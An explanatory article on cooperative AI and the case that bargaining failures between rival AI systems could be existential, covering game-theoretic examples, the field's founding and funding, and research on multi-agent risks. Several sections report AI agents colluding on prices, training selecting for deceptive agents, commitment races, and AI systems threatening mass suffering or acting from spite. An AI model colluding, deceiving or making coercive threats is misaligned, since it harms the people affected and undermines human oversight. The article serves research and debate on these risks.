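# Cooperative AI and existential risk: the argument and its critics

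## What cooperative AI is and what counts as an existential threat

Cooperative AI is a field of artificial intelligence research that aims to help agents improve their joint welfare. The agents may be people, machines or organisations, and the problems range from two cars merging on a motorway to states negotiating over weapons. The field took its present shape around 2020, though game theorists, economists and computer scientists had worked on its problems for decades. Some of its supporters argue that powerful AI systems acting for rival owners could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control by failing to cooperate, even if each system does what its owner wants. Others think this worry is misplaced or too speculative, and some fear instead that AI systems will cooperate with one another at people's expense.

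### Cooperation failures

The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries have promised to share medical supplies in a pandemic. Each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to share (cooperate) or hoard (defect). The numbers below stand for how good each outcome is, first for country A and then for country B.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
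| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shares, A gets 3 by sharing and 5 by hoarding. If B hoards, A gets 0 by sharing and 1 by hoarding. A does better by hoarding in both cases, so A hoards, and B hoards too because it faces the same payoffs. Each gets 1, though each could have had 3 if both had shared. This is a cooperation failure, an outcome that is worse for all the parties than another they could have reached together. It can happen without stupidity, malice or misunderstanding. Both governments already know the whole table, so more information would not help them, and either could break a promise to share without penalty.

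A binding promise would help. If A can credibly commit to share if and only if B shares, B gets 3 by sharing and 1 by hoarding, so B shares. Repetition can also work. Suppose the two countries face the same choice repeatedly, and each stops sharing for good once the other has hoarded. Hoarding once then gains a country 2 points today (5 instead of 3) but loses it 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). If the chance of a further round is always *p*, the expected loss is 2*p*/(1 − *p*), which is at least as large as the gain when *p* is at least one half. The arrangement collapses, however, if hoarding once would leave the other side unable to retaliate.

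Suppose two drivers approach each other on a road with no rule about sides. If both keep left, or both keep right, they pass safely and each gets 1. Otherwise they collide and each gets 0. This is a game of pure common interest, meaning that whatever is better for one driver is better for the other. Neither has any reason to lie or break a promise, so they can fail only through misunderstanding. Failure among agents that share a goal is called miscoordination, while the failure between the two countries, whose goals partly differ, is called conflict. The drivers can avoid a collision with one short message, such as "keep left", but if the two countries tell each other "we will share", each still has the same reason to hoard.

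### The founding paper

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The paper also criticizes AI researchers for concentrating on an unrepresentative kind of game. The celebrated successes in chess, Go and two-player poker all came in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to cooperate about. Such games are rare among possible games. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four possible results, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some common interest.

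In the same paper's citation count, around 10–15% of machine learning papers' citations to work on multi-agent situations went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers. The figures are rough because the cited papers were sorted by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", but the gap is wide.

The paper divides the abilities that cooperation needs into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. As an example of understanding, a self-driving car and everyone around it do better if the car's software can predict what others will do. That may depend on whether a pedestrian walking fast while looking at a phone has noticed the car, or whether a driver two lanes over urgently needs to cross. Dafoe and colleagues use "understanding" broadly, to include behaviour that has adapted to other agents through training or evolution, even without explicit reasoning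 about them.

Communication includes signals from people, such as a police officer's wave that means "go through the junction", which a self-driving car has to interpret correctly. It also includes signals between cars. In a narrow car park, a car might tell those behind it that it is waiting for another car to pull out. Cars of different makes would need a lot of shared vocabulary before they could travel safely in close convoy. Vocabulary is most of the problem when the parties' interests coincide, but when their interests conflict, the receiver must also judge whether a message is honest, and the parties may end up ignoring each other's messages.

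The two countries could not make credible commitments. Drivers can face the same problem. In busy traffic, car A needs to cross several lanes, and the driver of car B would make room if A would keep moving and not settle in B's lane. Similarly, a driver blocking the road while waiting for a parking space would gladly let the others past, but one of them might take the space. Everybody would gain from a promise that nobody can make credible. As Dafoe and colleagues point out, better understanding and communication cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma, in which the players already know everything relevant.

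Institutions are the rules and social structures that shape the game. They can be informal, like the convention of driving on one side of the road, or formal, like a congestion charge. The authors ask whether a navigation app could give a population of drivers a joint plan that works better than choosing separately and that each driver has a reason to follow. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that designing such institutions is harder and more important than playing well under existing rules. None of the four abilities is benign in itself. The authors acknowledge, for example, that the skill of making promises believable also makes threats believable.

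The paper also distinguishes cooperative agents from tools that help people cooperate. Translation software is a tool, since its users still do their own negotiating, with fewer misunderstandings. An assistant program that answers email without supervision is closer to an agent, and fully self-driving cars may decide among themselves who goes first at a junction, without involving their passengers. As agents become more capable, more of the successes and failures of cooperation occur between machines. The distinction matters for extreme risks. A tool that helped governments verify an arms agreement would be valuable even if no machine ever bargained on its own, whereas research on cooperative agents matters to the extent that people let them make decisions.

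### How the field took shape

Nine researchers organised the first workshop on cooperative AI, held on 12 December 2020 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. In *Workshop: Cooperative AI*, Graepel, Amodei and colleagues (2020) invited papers on topics such as negotiating agents, trust and reputation, and resolving commitment problems. The talks also covered subjects well outside engineering. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argued that preferences and reciprocity alone cannot explain human cooperation, which also depends on rules that third parties enforce. Fearon asked whether there could be an AI of constitutional design.

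Months later, on 4 May 2021, a commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. More recent accounts name the funder as Macroscopic Ventures, which is the same body under a new name, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry. The foundation has legally existed since 30 June 2021, according to the *Governing document* entry in the British Charity Commission's register.

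The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the foundation shows modest spending of about £4.2 million over the three years to the end of 2024. In June 2026, five organisations, including the foundation, offered a larger sum of up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), gave as one reason for the funding that most safety evaluations still examine models in isolation.

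The Cooperative AI Foundation's description of its purpose has shifted a little. Its charitable objects define cooperative intelligence as methods for "achieving or enhancing cooperation". Its 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, gave the mission as being able to "understand and control the extent to which those AI systems cooperate". The later wording allows for cases in which less cooperation would be better.

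### One system and many systems

Much AI safety research concerns single-system alignment, which means making one AI system try to do what its own user or developer wants. Dafoe and colleagues call this "vertical" coordination, between an agent and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. They see cooperative AI as mainly about "horizontal" coordination, among several principals who want different things. Researchers in this area take the agents' basic preferences as given and study what the agents can achieve together.

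When alignment succeeds, human and machine have a pure common interest, like the two drivers on the empty road. But if each of the two countries hands its decision about medical supplies to a perfectly aligned system, the payoffs in the table stay the same. Hoarding still gets country A 5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0, so a system that faithfully serves country A hoards unless it has some means of commitment that the governments lacked. Whether highly capable systems would have such means is contested, and much of the dispute over existential risk depends on the answer.

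That dispute mostly concerns a multipolar scenario, meaning a future in which several powerful AI systems or AI-equipped groups coexist and none dominates. A company running ten thousand agents does not by itself make a future multipolar, because the company is a single principal and can redesign the agents if they get in each other's way. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a single actor directs the agents in most current multi-agent deployments, although agents that belong to different actors are beginning to meet on shared digital infrastructure. If one system or group came to dominate all the rest, there would be far less to bargain over. Such a future might be terrible, but cooperation failure between rival AI systems would not be the main reason.

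### What would count as existential

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), distinguished endurable risks from terminal ones. People can recover from or cope with an endurable disaster, however destructive, while a terminal one kills or irreversibly cripples its victims. For one person, a terminal outcome might be death, severe and permanent brain injury or a life sentence. Existential risks are terminal risks for humanity as a whole.

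The second half of the definition needs some defence, since "existential" suggests a question of survival. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives cases that analysts regard as about as bad as extinction although people survive. A nuclear war might reduce the survivors to subsistence, and advanced civilisation might never return. An oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Greaves also finds extinction alone an imprecise test. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the extinction has to be premature. She also would not automatically count the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by successors, including artificial ones, whose lives went just as well. One of the definitions she considers therefore refers to the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The plainer definition counts human extinction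 whatever comes after it.

Claims about AI differ greatly depending on which outcome the speaker means. Extinction is the hardest to argue for, because it requires explaining how a war or some other process would reach every group of people on Earth, including the remote and the well prepared, and leave too few survivors to recover.

Permanent loss of control need not involve any deaths, but it must be irreversible, and not every definition of "loss of control" requires that. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed existing definitions and found that some refer only to the loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require that there be no clear path to regaining control. An AI system that ran unsupervised for a week before engineers shut it down could meet one of the looser definitions without being anywhere near an existential catastrophe. Even in a much graver case,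 observers could not be sure that the loss was permanent. Greaves points out that someone judging an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover shortly afterwards could think it very likely to last for ever and still not know that it would. Claims about permanent loss of control are therefore claims about probability, and they also depend on how people would fare afterwards.

Some harms are very large but recoverable. COVID-19 is one example, which Dafoe and colleagues use to show the stakes of cooperation in general. Writing in 2020, they put the deaths in the millions and the economic damage in the tens of trillions of dollars. They attributed the world's poor preparation partly to cooperation problems, such as the pressure on governments to break agreements about supplies once a crisis begins. The pandemic was endurable by Bostrom's test, and a war between AI-equipped states could kill far more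 people and still be endurable. The many cooperation failures on a terrible scale in history are good grounds for expecting more. They are much weaker evidence for extinction or a permanent loss of control, which would require a further step that none of them included.

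## The argument in general form, and how strong a claim each proponent makes

The argument that cooperation failures between AI systems could be existential has four premises.

1. Many capable AI systems will act for different parties in high-stakes settings.
2. Good behaviour by each system does not guarantee a good joint outcome.
3. Cooperative capabilities (understanding others, communicating, making credible commitments and building institutions) will not arise by default, at least not in time or in the right form.
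4. Some of the resulting failures would be irreversible.

If all four are true, the world could solve single-system alignment and still face some risk of extinction or permanent loss of control, which research on cooperative AI might reduce. The conclusion is only about what could happen. To say how likely it is, one would also have to estimate how often such failures would occur and what share would be irreversible.

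### How well supported the premises are

The prediction that many AI systems will act for different parties needs the least argument. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that agents that act and adapt on their own have a competitive advantage over systems that wait for a person's approval. As more people deploy such agents, they will interact more often. Groups of AI agents were still fairly rare in early 2025, but some were already trading assets worth millions of dollars or recommending actions to military commanders. The prediction could hold even if many agents ran on the same few models, since two copies of one model can still negotiate for rival companies. Their similarity might help them predict each other, though it would also make them prone to the same mistakes at the same time.

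AI agents that each behave well can together produce a bad result for everyone, as a small-scale example shows. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user could choose one later and cancel the rest. This serves the user well, but if thousands of assistants did the same, hardly anyone could find a table.

Hammond and colleagues also make a much stronger claim, that capable, aligned agents may produce "arbitrarily disastrous outcomes" even when their objectives are very similar. Game theory does allow losses of any size. In the example of the two countries deciding whether to share medical supplies, suppose each still gets 3 if both share and 5 if it alone hoards, but now gets −1,000 if both hoard and −1,001 if it alone shares. Hoarding is still the better choice whatever the other country does, because 5 is more than 3 and −1,000 is more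 than −1,001. Both therefore hoard, and each gets −1,000.

Real situations may not have payoffs like these. In a nuclear crisis, giving way is usually better than mutual destruction, so each side has a reason to back down, and disaster would require a miscalculation or an irreversible commitment. Bitter opposition between their owners would also limit what better agents could do. Hammond and colleagues accept this, but they think that pure opposition is rare and that well-meaning people often get drawn into conflicts.

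The argument depends most on its third premise, that cooperation will not come by default. If AI systems became good at cooperating as a side effect of becoming more capable, the failures that game theory allows would seldom happen, and a separate field of research would have little to add.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They are less hopeful about agents whose goals differ, because greater capability does not remove the incentives for conflict and may help the agents act on them. A negotiator who is unsure how much the other side will accept must still weigh a better deal against the risk of refusal, however clever both sides are. Hammond and colleagues compare AI systems that have outgrown human quarrels to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still fight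 among themselves.

Useful abilities might also take harmful forms. For example, ransomware becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's files after payment. Timing is another concern, because companies have good commercial reasons to develop protocols that let agents communicate, but may invest too little in tools for monitoring agents and reporting incidents.

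On the other side, AI systems could search through many more possible settlements than human negotiators can, check whether parties are keeping their agreements, or act as mediators. A sufficiently capable system might even work out for itself how to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues say only that general advances in AI "may not" solve bargaining problems by default. Torges makes the stronger claim, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, that developers cannot safely leave the problem to their systems, because training may already have given those systems incompatible ideas of an acceptable deal.

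The premise about irreversibility has the thinnest support, although the whole existential claim depends on it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offer a way to think about it, borrowed from engineering:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope

The signs loosely represent how the factors interact. A chemical plant can reduce the risk of a leak by using less dangerous substances (hazard), building far from houses (exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (vulnerability). If a leak still happens, the harm depends on how well people can cope and recover. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that if people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero.

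Irreversibility also raises the standard of reliability that cooperation would have to meet. An otherwise excellent record of 99 successes in 100 would be worthless if the world could not recover from the one failure. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines", so a 99% chance of success is two nines and a 99.9% chance is three. Suppose rival AI systems go through 100 independent crises and have a 99% chance of settling each one peacefully. The chance that they settle all 100 is only about 37%. With three nines, it is about 90%.

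None of this shows that a cooperation failure would be irreversible. Torges says that rivals might be unable to fight a limited war and then return to negotiations, either because their weapons are too destructive or because they have made commitments they cannot revoke. These are reasons to expect lasting damage, but they do not show that the damage would reach everyone.

### The risks that Hammond and colleagues describe

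*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025, is the fullest survey of how groups of AI agents might fail. It excludes dangers that would arise in much the same way from a single system, including the ordinary alignment problem. It sorts the remaining failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

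Two self-driving cars would miscoordinate if one followed American rules and pulled right for an ambulance while the other followed Indian rules and pulled left, and together they blocked the road. In the report, "conflict" covers much more than fighting, including lawsuits and the depletion of a shared fishing ground.

Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition. When German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high. Collusion is hard to fit into the four-premise argument, since better cooperative capabilities could make collusion worse.

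The report also describes seven risk factors, which are conditions that make such failures more likely.

| Risk factor | How it can lead to failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One party knows something important that another cannot check. | A buyer who cannot trust the seller's word turns down a used car that is in good condition. |
| Network effects | Connections between agents spread errors or magnify small changes. | A developer's update accidentally cuts off a vast number of agents that depend on its model. |
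| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour harmful traits. | Developers keep the agents that beat their rivals, and those agents turn out to be more deceptive. |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another's reactions until events run out of control. | Trading algorithms contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. |
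| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or they make commitments that are too rigid. | The Soviet Union built its "Dead Hand" system to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has. | A termite colony builds a mound, which a single termite could not do. |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers use many agents at once or exploit the links between them. | Many weak computers flood a website with traffic and knock it offline. |

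The factors can combine. Two states might enter a conflict because each has private information about its own strength, escalate it through a feedback loop, and then fail to end it because neither trusts the other's promises.

The evidence is much stronger for some of these dangers than for others. The report contains thirteen case studies: three from history, seven from other researchers' work and three from the authors' own experiments. Emergent agency is the only risk factor without a case study, and the authors call discussion of it among advanced AI agents "necessarily quite speculative". Several experiments with groups of language models produced failures, though in simulated settings. The only actual deaths in the case studies occurred in 2003, when an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft, killing the two people aboard. The operators had a minute to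 override the system but trusted it.

Hammond and colleagues mention the possibility that multi-agent failures could be existential. They introduce research on catastrophic and existential risks with the words "more speculatively", cite Andrew Critch and others for scenarios of that kind, and say that they themselves want "more concrete examples at a more modest scale". They also refer in passing to an eventual "loss of control", again citing other researchers. They themselves claim that the risks are severe, neglected and different from those of single systems, and that most of them had not yet emerged when they wrote. They therefore support the first three premises and leave the fourth mostly to others. Their report has 44 authors and states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, so some of them may not endorse even its strongest claims.

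### From millions of lives to extinction

Dafoe and colleagues, who wrote the field's founding paper, put the stakes of several global cooperation problems "in the trillions of dollars or millions of lives". Their examples are disarmament, avoiding nuclear war, climate change, global commerce and pandemic preparedness. Better cooperation might ease these problems between people and states, though they add that the new field will not focus on them immediately. They do suggest that improving humanity's ability to cooperate further may be critical for solving its increasingly complex problems. None of this requires the premise about irreversibility. Someone who thought AI would never threaten human survival could accept all of it and still want the research, because preventing even one war or pandemic would justify a great deal of work.

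Hendrycks and Mazeika list cooperative AI among twelve research problems whose solution could make an existential catastrophe from AI less likely. They rate each problem on a three-point scale for importance (how much risk substantial progress would remove), neglectedness (how little attention the problem receives) and tractability (how much progress extra resources would probably bring). Cooperative AI gets the top score for importance and neglectedness, and the lowest for tractability. Only one other problem, building AI systems that can do moral philosophy, has the same scores. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the ratings rough estimates.

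Hendrycks and Mazeika's reasons differ from the argument in the four premises. They think cooperation makes conflict less likely, but they also see it as a defence against AI systems that are already misaligned. Cooperative systems could act together to restrain a system that was seeking power, or help people escape harmful arrangements they had come to depend on. A reader could doubt that well-aligned systems would ever fight one another and still accept this case for the research. Their claim is also modest. They say that cooperative AI "could partially help" to rein in weaponised systems, and that none of the approaches to weaponisation they list would solve the problem. They say that people often consider existential risk from AI improbable, and mention single-digit percentage estimates for the next century. Those estimates cover AI as a whole, so the share due to cooperation failures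 would be smaller.

Torges goes further, calling catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems a "unique existential risk" and saying that the worst cases could end in human extinction "or even worse outcomes". He also thinks that alignment would not remove the risk. His essay appeared on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group. According to *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, the group wants to prevent suffering on a cosmic scale, including suffering that powerful agents might cause deliberately. Its main concern is such suffering rather than extinction, which helps to explain how an outcome could be worse than extinction. The group also argues that more cooperative AI would be valuable to anyone who cares about the long-run future, whether or not they share its priorities.

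Torges makes a very strong claim about how bad the worst outcome could be and a much weaker one about how likely it is. He says he is sketching arguments to encourage further work, and that his models are meant more to illustrate how to tackle particular questions than to reach robust conclusions. He also does not treat disaster as inevitable, because developers might agree to build compatible systems or a single joint one, and many advanced systems might be reasonable enough to settle their differences by discussion.

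Critch also refers explicitly to extinction. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he tells several stories in which "humanity dies out as a result of AI technology" although no single person, organisation or machine is the cause. Competition drives the events, so the stories do not depend on a war between AI systems. A detailed story can answer the complaint that nobody has described a path to extinction, but it cannot show how probable that path is.

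The proponents all think that interactions between agents deserve study in their own right and that people should not expect every cooperation problem to be resolved without deliberate effort. They differ mainly over how severe the damage could be.

### What institutions endorsed in 2026

The joint funding call of June 2026 shows how widely the milder claims had spread. Google DeepMind announced it with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation; the Cooperative AI Foundation; and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported it. The call offered up to $10 million in total, with up to $300,000 for each exploratory project and between $300,000 and $1 million for each more ambitious one.

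They asked for research in four areas:

- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- the ways in which networks of agents acquire new abilities or become unstable
- the systems that agents would use to establish identity, reputation and commitments
- methods for monitoring agents in use and limiting the harm they do together

The funders accept that many agents will soon act for different parties. The call, published on the Cooperative AI Foundation's website, describes a focus on the safety and alignment of individual models as "insufficient" and predicts that market forces will solve some of the problems but not others. This is a mild version of the premise that cooperation will not come by default. The funders built it into their grant criteria, one of which was whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives made it unlikely that commercial interests would solve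 the problem.

Neither the announcement nor the call mentions extinction or existential risk. Google DeepMind's examples of what might go wrong are an unpredictable flurry of economic activity and new security challenges. The call lists Critch's work on existential safety among the earlier research it builds on, but citing that work doesn't imply accepting its most alarming conclusion. The five organisations endorsed the research but took no position in these texts on whether humanity's survival depends on it.

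The Australian government has shown a similar interest. Its industry department paid for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. The report follows up earlier work on analysing such risks, and a notice at the front states that its publication does not commit the government to any particular course of action.

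## The case from failed bargaining between powerful AI systems

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have developed the existential argument furthest for bargaining failure, a kind of cooperation failure in which a negotiation ends in conflict even though some agreement would have been better for every party. Clifton (2020) set out a research agenda on the subject in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, and Torges condensed the case into an essay the following year.

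Proponents argue that an intelligent negotiator can know that a deal exists without knowing which of many deals to accept. Aligning each system with its owner does not settle the choice either, because each system then has a reason to hold out for the deal its owner prefers. Two systems that hold out for different deals may fight.

### The Cuban missile crisis

Torges's main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The American and Soviet governments were both "aligned" in a loose sense, because each would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to fighting one. Torges thinks both sides would probably have preferred complete surrender to such a war. He argues that even superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been certain of avoiding it.

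The Cuban missile crisis ended in a deal, which makes it an odd example of failed bargaining unless luck made the difference. The Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba, while the United States promised not to invade the island and quietly removed its own missiles from Turkey. The analogy to AI systems is also weaker because some of the danger came from slow messages and from officers acting out of their leaders' sight, and better technology might fix both. The crisis does show that two parties can agree on what the worst outcome would be and still move towards it. Whether that could happen to far more intelligent parties is a question for game theory.

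### Many possible deals

Two friends want to go to a concert. One prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky, but each would rather go with their friend to the concert they like less than go alone to the one they prefer.

| | Second goes to Bach | Second goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First goes to Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First goes to Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both have chosen the same concert, neither gains by switching alone. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. This game has one for each concert, and a third in which each friend chooses at random with odds that make the other indifferent between the concerts. The first goes to Bach with probability 3/5, because the second then expects 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 from Bach and 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 from Stravinsky. By the same reasoning, the second goes to Stravinsky with probability 3/5. They meet at Bach with probability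 3/5 × 2/5 = 0.24, and at Stravinsky with the same probability, so they miss each other 52% of the time. Each expects 1.2, which is less than the 2 that either would get from meeting at the other's preferred concert.

In real life, the friends would telephone each other. A call would be enough for two drivers who don't care which side of the road they use, but here either friend can announce a choice and hang up. Torges accepts that the problem disappears if one party visibly moves first, since the other then does best to follow. If they choose at the same moment, they may or may not meet. Repeating the game can even encourage stubbornness. The first friend gives up a payoff of 2 by staying away from Stravinsky tonight, but if the second then goes to Bach on every later evening, the first gains 1 each time and is ahead by the third of those evenings.

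A dispute over territory can have the same structure. Suppose two AI systems must divide territory worth 100, and a war would leave each of them with 20. One proposes a split, and the other can accept it or fight. Any offer between 20 and 80 leaves both better off than war would. The proposer's rule is to offer 40, but the responder has committed itself to refusing anything less than 50. They fight, each gets 20, and 60 of the 100 is lost. The responder could have had 40 by accepting the offer, and the proposer could have kept 50 by offering 50.

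The responder's commitment can get it a better offer. Without it, a proposer who knew that the responder would take anything above 20 could offer 21. If the proposer sees and respects the commitment, the responder gets 50, which is 29 more. Torges suggests that AI systems might acquire such commitments through competition in training or by imitating people, or that their overseers might install them deliberately.

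People differ in what they consider an acceptable offer. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to share some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Torges cites research in which the average offer was usually 42–48% of the money among Western university students but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. If upbringing can cause such differences between people, separate training might cause them between AI systems. He also cites studies in which people cooperated less with people from other cultures than with people from their own, but he calls this weak evidence because mistrust of strangers could explain it.

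Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk found a similar effect when they used an algorithm called LOLA to train programs to play repeated versions of Bach or Stravinsky and the prisoner's dilemma. Programs from separate training runs cooperated well in the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, but often did badly together in Bach or Stravinsky. These programs were far simpler than an AI system that could discuss the problem, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often capable systems would fail.

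### What each side knows and believes

War can also result from a calculated risk. Suppose the proposer still gets 20 from fighting but does not know how strong the responder is. A weak responder would get 20 from war, and a strong one 45. Either kind would accept an offer of 45, which leaves the proposer with 55. An offer just above 20 leaves the proposer with almost 80 if the responder is weak, but leads to war if the responder is strong. If the proposer thinks there is a 70% chance that the responder is weak, the low offer is worth about 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62. That is more than 55, so a rational proposer accepts a 30% chance of war.

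A strong responder would like to reveal its strength, but a weak one would also claim to be strong, so the proposer has no reason to believe either. Proof would help if the responder could supply it, but AI systems might find this harder than states do. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, an analysis of conflict between people and AI, lists the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities and of interpreting AI systems among the likely causes of bargaining failures. Both difficulties could also arise between two AI systems that cannot inspect each other.

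So far, both sides could agree on the odds. Torges's "prior selection problem" arises when they start with different prior beliefs about what the other is hiding. One system might believe that its threat is credible while the other takes it for a bluff. Or suppose each is 70% sure of winning a war for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whatever the outcome. Each then values war at 60, so no division of the prize can satisfy both. If each would lose more than 20 by fighting, both would prefer an even split to war. Larger expected losses therefore help to keep the peace, but they also make any war that does happen worse.

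Different priors might come from something as trivial as the random numbers used to initialise a neural network, or from the opponents it happened to meet in training. More evidence would normally bring beliefs closer together, but a rival has reasons to hide its intentions, and its past behaviour may fit several theories of what it would do in a crisis that has never occurred. Torges argues that misperception seems more likely to cause conflict than to prevent it, but does not claim that such differences always lead to disaster.

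### Commitment races

A commitment to refuse less than 50 helps the responder only if the proposer learns of it in time. Each side therefore has a reason to bind itself first, which creates a commitment race. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In his version, both drivers get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither does, they crash and each gets −10. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other no sensible choice except to swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

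DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the centre in April 2026, describes how this could happen to AI systems. Two systems each create a successor that can never demand less than 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, and by then both have locked in their demands. They could have made their demands conditional, to be dropped if the other side had made an incompatible one. But a system might prefer a rigid demand because it worries that its rival would exploit a conditional one by demanding more.

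Transparency can either reduce or increase the risk of dangerous commitments. Clifton notes that a country that watches its rival closely is likely to notice the construction of a doomsday device, but also that a driver has less reason to throw out a steering wheel if nobody can see it. A system may also choose not to observe its rival's commitments. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), DiGiovanni imagines that Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated bargaining procedure but cannot yet prove that she will follow it. Bob might use the delay to commit to a high demand, expecting her to give way when she learns of it. Alice can remove that incentive by making sure she cannot learn what Bob has committed to. Bob can do the same, and then neither knows the other's commitments.

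DiGiovanni does not assume that the two sides will reach an equilibrium. Players who guess wrongly about each other may never reach a peaceful equilibrium, even if one exists. Such an equilibrium can look like a solution because game theorists often assume that each player correctly anticipates the other's strategy.

### Agreeing on how to agree

Two systems that foresaw these dangers might agree in advance on a rule for dividing things, but each would have a reason to argue for the rule that favours it, so choosing the rule becomes another bargain. In Torges's variant of the concert game, one concert produces the larger total and the other a more equal division, so a rule that maximises the total and a rule that favours equality lead to different concerts. A rule for choosing rules would have the same problem, which is why Torges writes of "incompatibility problems all the way down".

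This regress shows that agreement isn't guaranteed, but not that it is unlikely. People often end such arguments by following a precedent or tossing a coin. If the two friends tossed a fair coin, each would get 2.5 on average, compared with 1.2 from guessing. One of them could hold out for a biased coin, but many negotiators would accept even odds as an obvious compromise. High-stakes disputes may offer no compromise as obvious, especially if the two sides disagree about what would count as equal.

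Torges thinks that today's developers could solve the problem more easily than their systems could, because they know less. A developer who cannot tell which rule will favour its system has little reason to fight over the choice and a strong reason to avoid war. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues similarly for some early agreements, because certain deals benefit everyone only while nobody knows how the future will turn out, and waiting for more information could make them impossible. Developers could, for example, train their systems in shared environments or test each new system against the existing ones. In Torges's simple model, though, coordination is close to certain only when one developer is clearly ahead, and in a close race the developers have a bargaining problem of their own.

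### Outcomes worse than extinction

Researchers at the centre think a conflict could be worse than extinction mainly because of threats. In one of Clifton's examples, a target that gives in to a threat loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. The threatener has no reason to go ahead after a refusal, so it might be bluffing unless it has committed itself to act. If it has, and the target has committed itself never to give in, the harm happens although neither wanted it.

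An effective threat targets whatever its recipient most wants to prevent. For a system that faithfully protects people, that might be human suffering. A powerful enough rival could threaten to cause suffering on an enormous scale, and then be committed to carrying out the threat.

Some systems might also value harm for its own sake. In the 2022 essay *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton notes that training can favour spite if it rewards agents for beating their opponents, whatever their own score. An agent trained this way could come out ahead by accepting a small loss to inflict a larger one. Spite also makes agents less averse to war, because their enemies' losses partly compensate for their own.

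Each of these possible routes to a terrible outcome requires several unlikely-sounding steps. The threatener must be able to cause suffering on that scale, choose to threaten it, and fail to get its way. Clifton considers pure spite unlikely. The centre also accepts in its overview that its work on conflict matters more clearly to people who prioritise preventing suffering than to others concerned with the long-run future.

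### Would intelligent agents see the waste and settle?

The natural reply is that highly intelligent agents would notice they were about to destroy 60 of their 100 and would find a way to avoid it. Clifton describes one such way, taken from the political scientist Robert Powell. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100 that they cannot divide. The stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 from fighting, whoever won. War is therefore worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the stronger country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the weaker. If both trust the same war simulator, and the loser honours the result, they can give the territory to the simulated winner. This avoids the war and raises their expected gains to 60 and 40.

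Eidenmüller (2024), in *Game Over*, is optimistic based on the study of ordinary negotiation. He expects AI to give the parties so much information, at such low cost, that they could normally agree quickly, near the middle of a bargaining range they can see. He adds that sophisticated negotiators will try to shift the range itself, so some of the contest would move to an earlier stage.

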